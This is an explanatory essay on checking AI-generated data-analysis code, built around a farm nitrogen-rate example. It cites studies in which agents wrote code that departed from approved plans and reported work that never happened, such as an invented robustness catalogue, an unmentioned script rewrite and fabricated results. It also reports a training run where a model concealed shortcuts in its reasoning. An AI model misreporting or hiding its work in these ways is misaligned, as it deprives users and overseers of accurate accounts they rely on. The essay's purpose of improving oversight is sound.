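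Much of this advice concerns models that make predictions, such as how to divide data between training and testing, so it only partly applies to a language model that writes code. Anyone who knows pandas can read and check the script as they would any other, even though nobody can read the model that wrote it. The expert's time is then better spent on the output. A grower, for example, could ask the adviser whether 173 pounds makes sense for this soil after last year's crop. A cooperative or firm that reuses one prompt every spring should repeat its known-answer test whenever the supplier changes the model.

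The guidance on records suits farms because it requires some records even when the analyst is the only user. For the nitrogen trial, one folder would be enough if it held the data files, the corrected approach, the script, the name and version of the model, the test results, the prices used, and who approved the rate and when. If the crop does poorly, the grower can then find out whether the script, the data or the weather was the cause. A saved conversation isn't enough, because the same prompt may produce different code next year.

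The AQuA Book also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a review. One reason to set one is that prices change. Figures in the Precision Farming Dealer article show that urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, rose from about $600 a ton in early February 2026 to at least $750 by late March. If nitrogen in the example went from $0.60 to $0.80 a pound, the best rate would fall from 173 to 164 pounds. Keeping the old rate would cost less than a dollar an acre, so a sunset date before the next season is soon enough.

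### Trying the new rate on part of the land

For a modest change, the grower can put the new rate on most of the field and leave a few check strips at the usual 200 pounds. On the example's curve, corn at 173 pounds yields 188 bushels and the check strips yield 190. No one could reliably measure that gap in a field where yields vary by 35 bushels either way. If the script had recommended 80 pounds, the field would yield 154 bushels, 36 fewer than the strips, and the grower would notice. The grower can therefore use check strips to catch expensive mistakes, but not to determine whether 173 or 189 pounds is the better rate.

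The grower should compare profit as well as yield. The strips at 200 pounds produce more corn than the rest of the field but earn $8 an acre less. A single strip on poor ground could also mislead, so several strips crossing good and poor soil would be better.

For a large change, the grower can instead put the new rate only on the strips. Farms can run such trials without much trouble. Nebraska's On-Farm Research Network conducted more than 100 studies in the 2024 season, according to the Nebraska Corn Board (2025).

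Splitting the nitrogen into several doses makes part of the decision reversible. In the University of Nebraska's 2024 contest, entrants could apply nitrogen at planting, in June, and through the irrigation water on five later dates. They received leaf-nitrogen results before the last three (TAPS, *Farm Management Competitions Report*). A grower who holds some nitrogen back can correct a shortage in July but can't remove an excess already applied.

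A limit on how far the rate can move in one season reduces the damage from extreme results. Suppose the farm currently applies 200 pounds and never changes its rate by more than 20 pounds a year. The script's original answer of 478 pounds would then raise the rate only to 220, which costs about $12,000 over the farm compared with the best rate. Staying at 200 would have cost $4,000, so the grower still loses money from the error, but not the season's income. With the correct answer of 173, the limit holds the rate at 180 for a year, which costs about $250.

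### ChatGPT in a Nebraska cornfield

In the best-known field test of this arrangement, a research group entered ChatGPT-4o in the University of Nebraska's 2024 TAPS (Testing Ag Performance Solutions) contest, where it helped manage a corn plot alongside plots managed by experienced producers. The group supplied soil, weather and past performance data, and ChatGPT made decisions throughout the season. Walters (2026) reports in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* that the plot's yield ranked in the top third and was statistically higher than the average of the farmer-managed plots.

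It did worse on other measures. Its irrigation water-use efficiency was below average, and it wasn't among the best for profit. Walters attributes the limited returns to simple grain-marketing decisions. People, not ChatGPT, made those decisions, so profit is a poor measure of its advice.

The model performed poorly when it lacked weather forecasts, irrigation costs or information about how the field varied. The missing costs may help explain the water result, because the input attached no cost to water. High yield was also the easiest of the three goals to reach by spending more. Across the contest, differences in irrigation accounted for 52 percent of the variation in yield and differences in nitrogen for 21 percent, according to TAPS. Yet the most efficient team had the third-highest yield, 285 bushels an acre, with slightly less water than average and only 110 pounds of nitrogen.

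The researchers occasionally adjusted ChatGPT's recommendations because they knew the context or because conditions had changed, so the study is better evidence for supervised AI than for AI alone. The contest also had most of the safeguards that proponents of this view recommend. Each team had less than half an acre, split among three randomly placed plots, so nobody risked losing a farm. The rules capped each irrigation at one inch and each late dose of nitrogen at 30 pounds. University staff ran the machinery, and an unfertilized, unirrigated control showed what the land would produce without either treatment.

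One entry in one season can't establish much about AI in general, and ChatGPT-4o is now several generations old. The study also doesn't measure errors in generated code, because the model gave advice.

The same project continued in 2025 with live market and weather data. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that the team led by Nipuna Chamara, a university engineer, took first place for corn yield at the contest near Mead, Nebraska. The university's IANR News also called it a "winning contest entry". But the official results in Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) name another team as the winner of that award and don't list Chamara. University entries may not have been eligible. In 2024, a non-competing university plot narrowly outyielded the official winner. Until the discrepancy is explained, the 2025 win is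 weak evidence. The plots were again small, with each team's half acre split into four, according to TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition*.

### An English wheat trial with a cap and an agronomist

A trial from the 2025–26 season tests two of the safeguards. In *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a system for winter wheat in England. At sowing, a statistical model recommends the total nitrogen for the season. When rain, machinery or budget constraints disrupt the schedule, a language model proposes a new one. The season's total may not exceed the original recommendation, and an agronomist reviews every change.

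The language model handled 18 such cases on two commercial farms and two trial sites. In one, it applied the reasoning for feed wheat to wheat meant for milling. Millers typically require 13 percent protein, and protein rises with nitrogen. The agronomist caught the mistake and reversed it the same day. The cap would probably not have helped, because it only prevents applying too much nitrogen and the likely danger was too little.

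At the two trial sites, Wang and colleagues compared the adjusted plans with standard practice, using four plots for each.

| | Site C1: adjusted plan | Site C1: standard | Site C2: adjusted plan | Site C2: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, kg per hectare | 220 | 290 | 210 | 240 |
| Yield, tonnes per hectare | 6.28 | 6.14 | 6.72 | 6.90 |
| Protein | 12.90% | 13.33% | 14.16% | 13.90% |

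None of the differences in yield or protein was statistically significant, but with so few plots the trial could have missed a difference that mattered to a farmer. At C1, protein was just below the milling threshold under the adjusted plan and just above it under standard practice, so a buyer who enforces the threshold would treat the two crops differently even though the difference isn't significant.

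The previous season shows more clearly how a plan can look successful when a grower measures only yield. Wang and colleagues tested the original recommendations, without the language model, at five sites. Yield didn't differ significantly at any of them, but protein was lower at all five and significantly lower at four.

### What the law requires

The AQuA Book is guidance for government analysis, so its rule that someone else must check the work doesn't bind a farm. It names one law to discuss before choosing an AI model, the UK GDPR, which protects people when an organisation makes significant, purely automated decisions about them. A cooperative that let a model refuse credit to a member would have to look at that law more carefully than a farm that let one set a nitrogen rate, because refusing credit is a decision about a person rather than a field.

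The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not setting fertilizer rates.

Environmental rules apply however the grower arrived at the rate. Wang and colleagues mention the closed periods in England's Nitrate Vulnerable Zones as one reason a grower may be unable to follow a recommended schedule. A correct script can therefore recommend an unlawful application if nobody has given the model the dates of those periods.

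### Cost, short seasons and empty signatures

Many growers will object that these safeguards take up time they used the model to save. The government's actuaries expect modest savings. David Spreckley, who works on their use of AI, told Alderson that a realistic first aim is to cut a ten-hour process to eight hours and make the output 20 percent better. But some of the best safeguards on the farm are nearly free. The grower in the example would lose about $40 in profit by keeping five acres at the old rate, and would have some trouble with the applicator.

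Delay is a more serious drawback. A grower who tests 173 pounds on 25 acres and keeps the other 475 at 200 pounds for another year gives up about $3,800. That is a good reason to save small trials for large changes and use check strips for small ones. Some decisions can't wait, such as spraying when a disease is spreading. The Government Analysis Function accepts that urgent work may get less checking, but asks analysts to state openly which checks they didn't do. A grower can do that in a text message to the adviser, who may spot an important omission.

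A single season may also be a poor test. Wang and colleagues compared their statistical model's recommendations with 53 seasons of results from a long-running English experiment. In the median season, following the model would have produced 0.13 tonnes less grain per hectare than the best possible rate. In 2002 and 2022, the shortfall would have been two to three tonnes per hectare. A trial in an ordinary year would not have revealed that risk. The remedy is to keep the check strips every year, even after the new rate becomes standard.

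Limiting how much the nitrogen rate can change each year can lose money if the old rate is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a study of six English wheat fields where the national guide recommended 190 to 210 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, but the best rates ranged from 10 to 322. Suppose the grower's best rate were 100 pounds and errors cost the same as before. Lowering the rate from 200 by 20 pounds a year would lose $67,500 over four seasons compared with switching to 100 at once. The limit should therefore apply to the whole farm but not to the trial strips, which can go straight to 100. If the strips do well, the grower has grounds to lift the limit.

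Sign-off can also turn into a formality. England's Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance didn't detect. The agronomist in the wheat trial caught one mistake in 18 cases, but nobody planted errors to find out how many a reviewer would miss.

The AQuA Book describes how some British government departments keep reviewers alert. The tax authority has a small team that independently reviews a sample of the department's analyses, and the energy department trains its staff on a sabotaged model. A cooperative could copy both ideas cheaply. It could have an outside agronomist recheck a few recommendations each spring, and occasionally slip a script with a known fault into the approver's pile. If the approver signs it, the cooperative learns that the signature is unreliable before any fertilizer is spread.

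## Whether the stated approach describes the code that runs

A grower who can't read Python can still read a model's stated approach. Whether it is enough to approve the approach without checking the code depends on how closely the two match. If the code nearly always does what the approach describes, correcting the approach corrects the analysis, and a few minutes spent reading a page of plain English is strong oversight. If the two often differ, approving the approach shows only that the model interpreted the question correctly.

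Whether the plan matches the code matters most to people who favour reading, because the plan is the part of their procedure that growers can manage alone. It matters least to supporters of testing, since a known-answer test gives the same result whatever plan came before the code. For supporters of model review, frequent mismatches would be a reason to pay for a reviewer that compares the plan with the code. People who want to safeguard the decision need to know how much assurance a signature on a plan provides.

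Mismatches that are rare for each item are more common across a whole plan. Eight items in the nitrogen plan should be visible in the code. If the code carried out each item 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would carry out all eight in 78 percent of analyses.

### Good plans and faulty code at an eye clinic

The closest test comes from University College London. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital for a disease of the central retina. The original researchers had released their data and code, so the team could compare the model's work with a known result.

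The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes with three prompts. Chat is ordinary conversation, Code writes files and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language. One prompt asked the model to propose research questions, another gave it the outcomes to study and had it write and carry out its own plan, and the last supplied a finished plan to carry out. The team ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs, 18 of which included an analysis.

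The model chose the right statistical framework in all nine of its own plans, combining Kaplan-Meier curves with Cox regression. Kaplan-Meier curves show how long eyes take to reach an outcome, and Cox regression estimates how features such as starting vision change the rate at which they reach it. Seventeen of the 18 analyses finished, and their Kaplan-Meier estimates were almost identical. A statistician reading these plans would have had little reason to object to the choice of methods.

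The Cox regressions were less reliable. One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. In the published analysis, every five extra letters of starting vision raised the rate of reaching that level by 43 percent (hazard ratio 1.434). In these five runs, the quality of the plan was only loosely related to the code.

| Run | Plan | Code | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
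| Chat 1, own plan | The most precise: measure vision in steps of five letters, leave out the injection count | Treated vision as categories and crashed | None before the rerun |
| Cowork 2, own plan | The most detailed: leave out the injection count | Included it | 1.329 |
| Cowork 1, own plan | The least specific | Selected the right eyes and left out the injection count | 1.427 |
| Chat 2, supplied plan | Leave out the injection count | Included it | 1.219 |
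| Code 2, supplied plan | Leave out the injection count | Included it | 1.436 |

In the judgement of Wu and colleagues, the first two runs had the best of the nine plans and produced the worst outputs.

The injection count is the number of injections an eye has received. It rises for as long as doctors treat the eye, so it partly reflects how the treatment is going, and the formula can attribute to it some of the effect of starting vision. Something similar would happen in the nitrogen trial if the code added August leaf colour to the yield curve. Nitrogen raises yield partly by keeping leaves green, so with leaf colour in the formula, nitrogen would seem to have less effect.

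The supplied plan excluded the injection count from the formula and gave the reason. It also called for a table with several rows per eye, one for each time interval. In all eight completed runs with this plan, the code used such a table but still included the injection count in the formula. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of these runs. In the other four it was within half a percent of the published figure, so nobody could have found the fault from that result alone.

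Wu and colleagues suggest that models reproduce what a plan contains more reliably than they leave out what it deliberately omits. A follow-up fits this idea. The model never tested the assumptions behind its regressions in the original runs, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the team explicitly asked. "Filters: none" may therefore be one of the riskiest lines in the grower's plan. The grower can add an explicit step for the model to carry out, such as printing the number of rows before and after each step.

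The second error was a strict inequality, such as `>`, where the published analysis used one that includes the boundary, such as `>=`. It dropped the 184 eyes exactly at the cutoff, so all six Chat and Code runs that used the model's own plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. A nitrogen script that kept strips with `n_rate > 0` would lose the unfertilized strip in the same way.

Here the code filled a gap in the plan rather than contradicting it. Wu and colleagues think the model defaults to strict inequalities when nobody specifies the boundary. The supplied plan had explicit criteria, and seven of the eight completed runs that used it included 5,978 eyes. (The paper's text gives this number for all eight, but its table gives 5,809 for one Cowork run.) A more exact plan did improve the code, which supports spending time on correcting plans.

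The missing eyes also had little effect on the result. Five of the six runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which compounds to 1.44 over five letters, almost exactly the published figure. In other data, the cases on the boundary might be unusual, as the unfertilized strip is, and leaving them out could change the result more.

The third error made an analysis look better than it was. Concordance measures how often a statistical model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach the outcome first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. One Cowork run wrote its code in Python instead of R, the language of the published analysis, and split the eyes' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. It reported a concordance of 0.867, compared with the published 0.749. The same run reversed the direction of another result and confidently explained that eyes with better starting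 vision kept good vision for less time. Anyone choosing among the runs by concordance would have preferred this one, but printing the row count would have revealed the error.

The model could have caught some of these errors, since it gave the published figures of 5,978 eyes and 1.43 when asked about the study without any files attached. Its reports still repeated whatever the code produced, so a grower can't rely on the model to catch a wrong row count.

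### What the eye study can support

A good plan did not ensure correct code. The injection count went into the formula even though the written plan excluded it and gave a reason, so even a careful plan did not remove the need to check the formula. The improvement in eye counts suggests that plan quality does make a difference, and nine plans are too few to show that it doesn't.

Repeating a run could also reproduce an error exactly. A researcher who ran the eye study's analysis three times in Code mode would have seen 5,794 eyes every time and probably trusted the count more, although the repeats added no information. Repeats don't always agree, however. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* found that results varied even with identical settings, and in the eye study, Cowork's own plans led to 5,978 eyes twice and 5,794 once.

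The study used one data set, which people had already cleaned, and one model, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since replaced. With three repeats of each combination, its counts can't give an error rate for current models. The published analysis was also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues later found that it violated an assumption of Cox regression and didn't allow for two eyes belonging to the same patient, so a departure from it could in principle be an improvement. These limitations don't explain the injection count, because there the code contradicted the plan itself.

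### Where plan and code part

A model sometimes acknowledges an instruction but doesn't carry it out. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a business question about active customers, "excluding trial accounts". The model's explanation may confirm that it excluded those accounts while the query that runs still includes them. A reader who only checks the explanation against the plan will find that they match and miss the error, which is in the query.

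*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers that coding agents researched and wrote, and counted cases where the work didn't match the plan or the finished paper, such as when the code lacked a comparison that the plan promised. The rates were 17.9 percent for Claude Code, 20.5 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 33.3 percent for Kimi Code. These rates are probably too high for the grower's script, because a research project has many more steps than a nitrogen analysis and more chances to leave one out. But they show that the problem extends beyond one model and one hospital's data.

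The code can also stop matching the stated plan after a crash. In the eye study's first Chat run, the model's script crashed. The model corrected the script, ran it again and wrote up the second version without mentioning the change. The rerun's concordance was 0.700, so the corrected script did not reproduce the published 0.749.

The nitrogen plan could have the same problem, because it requires the analysis to stop if moisture readings are missing. An agent whose script has stopped will usually try to get it running again, and the easiest way is to fill the gaps with 15.5. The grower may have read the script carefully before the agent added the `fillna`. An agent should be free to revise a plan if it discloses the changes. The grower can tell it to ask before changing any item in the approved plan, and can compare the approved script with the final one to see which lines changed.

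In other cases the code runs, but the summary describes work that never happened. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that scored two historical texts for environmental and hereditary explanations. Its report described a robustness check consisting of a catalogue of 30 environmental passages and 14 hereditary ones. The code that ran contained only 10 scores of one kind and 11 of the other, and the agent had assigned all of them itself. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short. An AI judge gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

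It is harder to say how common such reports are. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of the cases its researchers inspected. But it notes that nearly all the evidence comes from expert review or a single AI judge, and that no known study has compared such verdicts, claim by claim, with labels from people working blind.

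Other evidence suggests that written accounts can match the code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the code that agents had committed in two projects. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings, and they supplied one script that reproduced every result. Most of the people surveyed had expected them to pick out flattering results. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the model's written results matched its logs in nearly all runs. In their study, problems arose mainly between the plan and the code, and the summaries mostly reproduced the resulting errors accurately.

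### Keeping a record that others can check

Dutta and Moharir want data agents to keep a trace, a record of the computation behind each answer. A trace has integrity if it meets seven conditions:

- It states the computation explicitly, including the filters, joins and measures.
- It contains a query or program that can run.
- It refers only to tables and columns that exist.
- Its operations are the ones the user asked for.
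- Running it again on the same data gives the same result.
- The reported answer follows from it.
- A reviewer can inspect it.

The nitrogen script with three faults meets most of these conditions. It runs, its columns exist, and it prints the same number every time. It fails on the operations, because the user asked for a match on field and strip and did not ask for a filter. A trace can meet all seven conditions and still rest on bad data, for example if the applicator numbered the strips backwards.

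Dutta and Moharir propose making the comparison easier by having the model first write an execution contract, which states its approach in a fixed format with separate entries for the tables, the join column, each filter, the grouping and the measure. A program can check whether every filter in the contract appears in the query. By default, the model would write the contract before seeing any data values, because a model that has seen the result can produce a plausible plan to fit it.

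In a test of the idea on 100 database questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its query with no preliminary step, after a plain-language summary of the intended steps, or after a contract.

| | Query only | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query ran | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Answer consistent with the query and any plan | 84% | 67% | 82% |
| Answer correct | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Correct answers whose query failed the checks | 11 of 20 | 13 of 22 | 11 of 24 |

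The second row is the most relevant to stated approaches. When the model began with a plain-language summary, 83 queries ran but only 67 answers passed the consistency check. With a contract, the two totals were equal. This supports writing the plan as short, separate items, as in the grower's table, rather than as a paragraph. The check itself may explain part of the advantage, though, because a program can match fixed entries to a query more easily than it can match sentences.

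The last row is less certain. About half the correct answers came from queries that failed the checks, just as half the eye-clinic runs with the supplied plan got the right hazard ratio from the wrong formula. But the 95 percent interval for the first column runs from 31.5 to 76.9 percent, and the checker also failed some valid queries because it couldn't prove them equivalent to the reference. Dutta and Moharir used a deliberately simple set-up with a small model, so the low accuracy is a poor guide to what current agents can do. They also didn't vary when the model received the data, so the benefit of planning first remains untested.

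Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google measured the reasoning a model writes while it works, whereas a stated approach is written for the user, and correcting one in a conversation is not a training penalty, so the finding doesn't show that stated approaches conceal anything. It does give developers a reason not to reward models for plans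 that merely read well, and users another reason not to treat a well-written plan as evidence that the code is sound.

### Comparing the plan, the code and the summary

The code can change during the work, so the grower needs to repeat the comparison after the run, using the final script. *Beyond the Text* (2026) does this for research papers in two stages. It first compares each paper's claims with the code, which can reveal that a named data set was really synthetic. It then runs the code and compares the output with the claims.

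The grower will find it easier to start by running the code. The agent should save the complete final script in one file, and the grower should run it from the beginning, in a new session, on a copy of the original data. If the script doesn't print the number in the summary, either the summary describes a different version of the script or the result depended on something an earlier step left in memory.

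Next, the grower compares each item of the plan with the line of code that carried it out and the sentence that reports it. Suppose the agent has corrected the join in the nitrogen script but not the other two faults, and recommends 189 pounds.

| Item | Approved plan | Code that ran | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Match on field and strip | Matches on field and strip | "Matched yields to applied rates" |
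| Filters | None | Keeps yields above 120; 3,500 rows become 3,000 | "Used cleaned yield data" |
| Missing values | Stop and report | Fills 500 moisture readings with 15.5 | No mention |
| Formula | Quadratic curve; nitrogen price divided by corn price | The same | "Calculated the most profitable rate" |
| Result | Change only if at least 15 pounds from 200 | 189 pounds | "189 pounds; no change needed" |

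Someone who read only the plan and the summary would find almost nothing to question, because both faults are in the middle column. The reviewer should then make the same comparison in reverse, tracing each claim in the summary back to the output that supports it. This would have exposed the invented catalogue of passages.

A second model can fill in the table, but a person should check the code itself for anything the plan excludes. In a formula, they should read every variable, because an excluded one is easy to miss when all the required ones are there. Wu and colleagues warn that line-by-line checking uses up much of the time the model saves. That matters little for twelve lines, but in a long agent session, the grower or an adviser could start by checking the number of rows that reach the curve fit, the formula, and any lines that changed after an error.

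How much of this work is necessary depends on how often code departs from a plan that a person has approved. Wu and colleagues' eight completed runs with a supplied plan come closest to measuring this, but all eight used one model and one data set. Two other studies have parts of a better design. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gives coding agents built on four models 497 software tasks, and varies or removes the plan to measure the effect. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) breaks each plan into units and scores from 0 to 3 how much of it the agent carried out, separately from whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. But its scoring doesn't penalize extra actions unless they replace or block a planned step. The filter in the nitrogen script is an extra action, so the script could lose few points for it.

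To settle the question, a study would give current models from several companies perhaps 200 real analyses with trusted reference results. A person would correct each plan before the code ran, and every plan would include an instruction to leave something out. The researchers would randomly assign each run to receive the plan as prose, as separate items, or not at all. Two analysts, working independently and without knowing whether the result was right, would check each plan item against the final code and list everything the code added. The researchers would then count how many mismatches had changed the answer, since some, like the 184 missing eyes, hardly matter.

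With 200 runs under an approved plan, a mismatch rate of 15 percent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the rate of harmful mismatches were close to zero, growers could reasonably approve a plan without reading the code. If it were one in ten, someone would still have to read the final script before the farm ordered fertilizer for 500 acres.

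## How many errors people find by reading

Someone who reads the final script before a farm uses its results to order fertilizer will probably miss some of the errors. When researchers plant errors in short programs or spreadsheets and ask people to look for them, finding two thirds is a good result for someone working alone on unfamiliar material. People who see only a plain-language explanation of the code miss serious flaws even when they expect the code to have some.

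Finding most of the errors may not be enough. A reader who corrects any two of the three errors in the nitrogen script still gets a rate that is off by at least 17 pounds per acre.

### People who see only the explanation

Many growers will read the model's account of its work and never open the code. The closest evidence about such readers is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), which tested whether people in marketing and sales could find the flaws in an AI's data analysis from a written description. Of the 26 participants, 18 said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

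The AI, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code until it ran without an error message, then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions where necessary to match the code and use plain language. Participants never saw the code, so the study covers flaws in the approach but not coding mistakes such as a bad join. The eight tasks used 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented television company, and every response had at least one flaw.

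The first survey had ten participants, all of whom used marketing data in their decisions at least once a month and none of whom had worked in programming or data science. To encourage care, Virk and Liu put a highlighted note on every task warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. They also required participants to restate the AI's method in their own words, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

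Even so, participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI looked for the conditions that would maximise sales but never tried a value outside the range in the company's past data. Nobody asked what would happen if the company spent more on advertising than it ever had, though asking this takes no statistical training. Most participants also didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out the season.

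The reviewers could criticise technical work to some extent. They identified 79 flaws, 72 percent of which involved data science. But they noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. When the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales, nobody named one that it should have added but didn't.

Omissions would cause the same problem in the nitrogen trial. The grower can question the use of 15.5 percent for missing moisture readings if the summary mentions it. But if the summary leaves out moisture, the grower has to remember that it belongs there, and the written plan is a useful reminder.

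In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. They gave 18 new participants responses divided into steps, and for half the tasks they also added two alternatives to each step. The steps made a large difference to the detection of only one flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with the steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With the alternatives added, only four of nine noticed.

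Groups this small could differ by that much by chance, and the AI had written new responses for the second survey. Still, it is worth asking for text divided into steps, because this takes no extra effort. People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

Llama 3.1 is an old model, and current ones would make fewer of these mistakes, but the participants' difficulty doesn't depend on the model. They knew enough to see that a sales analysis should account for the season, but most didn't apply that knowledge when the season came up in an unfamiliar statistical procedure. A grower who knows exactly how wet the corn was could also fail to apply that knowledge.

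### Scientists who accepted wrong code

Being able to read code doesn't prevent such lapses. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at the University of Michigan about their use of AI-written code and examined chat logs from ten of them. Most were confident that they could catch errors.

One researcher asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program had to smooth a recording over a window of a certain length, then remove duplicate events that fell close together. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines of working code, but the smoothing window was twice the intended length, and a block with the comment "merge close bursts" would not have merged anything. The researcher accepted the code and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

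This researcher was among those who said they read generated code line by line. The window length in the code differed from the correct one in the paper, so a reader could find the error, but only by comparing the two. A grower who reads the nitrogen script without comparing it with the written plan could overlook `dry_yield > 120` just as easily.

Another researcher gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that controlled a camera and asked for a new feature. ChatGPT added it but removed the lines that turned the camera on, and the researcher found out the next day, after a night without data. A third researcher asked which of two attention checks to use in an online study. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling, although the two did different things.

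These cases can't give an error rate, because O'Brien saw only some of the logs and wasn't looking for failures. O'Brien cites an earlier experiment in which programmers with moderate experience missed the errors in 39 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions.

Eleven of the 14 people interviewed checked code by running it and looking at the output, which works well for spotting a garbled table but not for spotting an error in a smoothing window. Four used the model's explanation as evidence that the code was correct. One had accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". This reasoning is circular because the same model wrote both the function and the paragraph.

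Scientists who supervise agents also rely heavily on explanations. In Hugie and colleagues' observations of tissue-image analysis, the ten scientists consulted the agent's written account 50 times and its code 31 times. Two never opened the code. By contrast, *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that every scientist who put ChatGPT's code into a notebook read it first, and all but one then ran it. However, one participant who had asked ChatGPT to explain some code admitted not knowing the code well enough to tell whether the explanation was wrong.

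### What experiments have measured

Long before language models, software engineers and spreadsheet researchers planted errors to measure how many of them people find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects the results. One person inspecting a piece of software typically found 20 to 40 percent of its errors. In nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, participants found an average of 60 percent.

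Detection rates vary widely around the average, depending on the error. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 percent of them caught even the simplest error, fewer than 10 percent caught each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), inspectors find close to 90 percent of mistakes only when these are typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas. People find about half of logical errors in mathematics, and far fewer omissions, which agrees with what Virk and Liu saw.

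In a 1993 study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users finished their inspections sooner than beginners but found no more errors.

Adding people helps more. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports two experiments in which people worked alone or in teams of three.

| What people inspected | Errors found by one person | Errors found by a team of three | Expected from three people with independent misses |
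|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |

The last column comes from multiplying each person's chance of missing an error, which assumes that the misses are independent. Real teams found fewer errors than this predicts, so people miss the same errors more often than chance would explain, as language models do. But most of the spreadsheet teams' advantage came from the errors that individuals found hardest to spot. People in that experiment worked alone before pooling their results, which would also be a good procedure for the grower, the crop adviser and the programmer.

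*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment and analyses the results of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of an AI chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four small faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, in each method the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made version of the third. Participants looked for the faults without running the code.

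| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A grower who receives a finished script is most like the readers in the last column, and one who worked through it with the model piece by piece is more like those in the middle column. If the three faults in the nitrogen script were as easy to find as these, and finding one did not affect the chance of finding another, a reader would have about a 30 percent chance of finding all three in unseen code and a 51 percent chance in code written with AI.

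Those estimates are probably too high for analysis code. Oertel and colleagues' participants knew that the code was faulty, and each task was a single method with a precise description beside it. They also needed no specialist knowledge to recognise the faults. A yield filter with a reassuring comment is harder to recognise as an error than a minus sign where there should be a plus.

In ordinary use, the model makes the errors and nobody tells the reviewer where they are. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) studied this with 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own database queries. The other ten described what they wanted to a tool based on GPT-4o, then checked and edited its queries. Both groups had the same 12 tasks, with hints about which columns to use.

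The people with the AI tool took 31 percent less time per query, but 46 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 64 percent for those who wrote queries by hand. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran cleanly and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict whether the answer was right, so a grower's satisfaction with a script isn't a reliable check. Newer models write better queries than GPT-4o did, but the experiment shows that people who can read code may still approve many wrong answers.

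### Why reading gets weaker

Someone who writes an analysis makes each decision in it and remembers some of them later. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment said they found 59 percent of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in code written with AI. Those who relied most on the chat took longer to find each fault. Spinellis (2026) explains part of the problem in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A programmer who doesn't understand the code can't finish the task without AI, but with AI can approve a change anyway, and nothing in the process reveals the lack of understanding.

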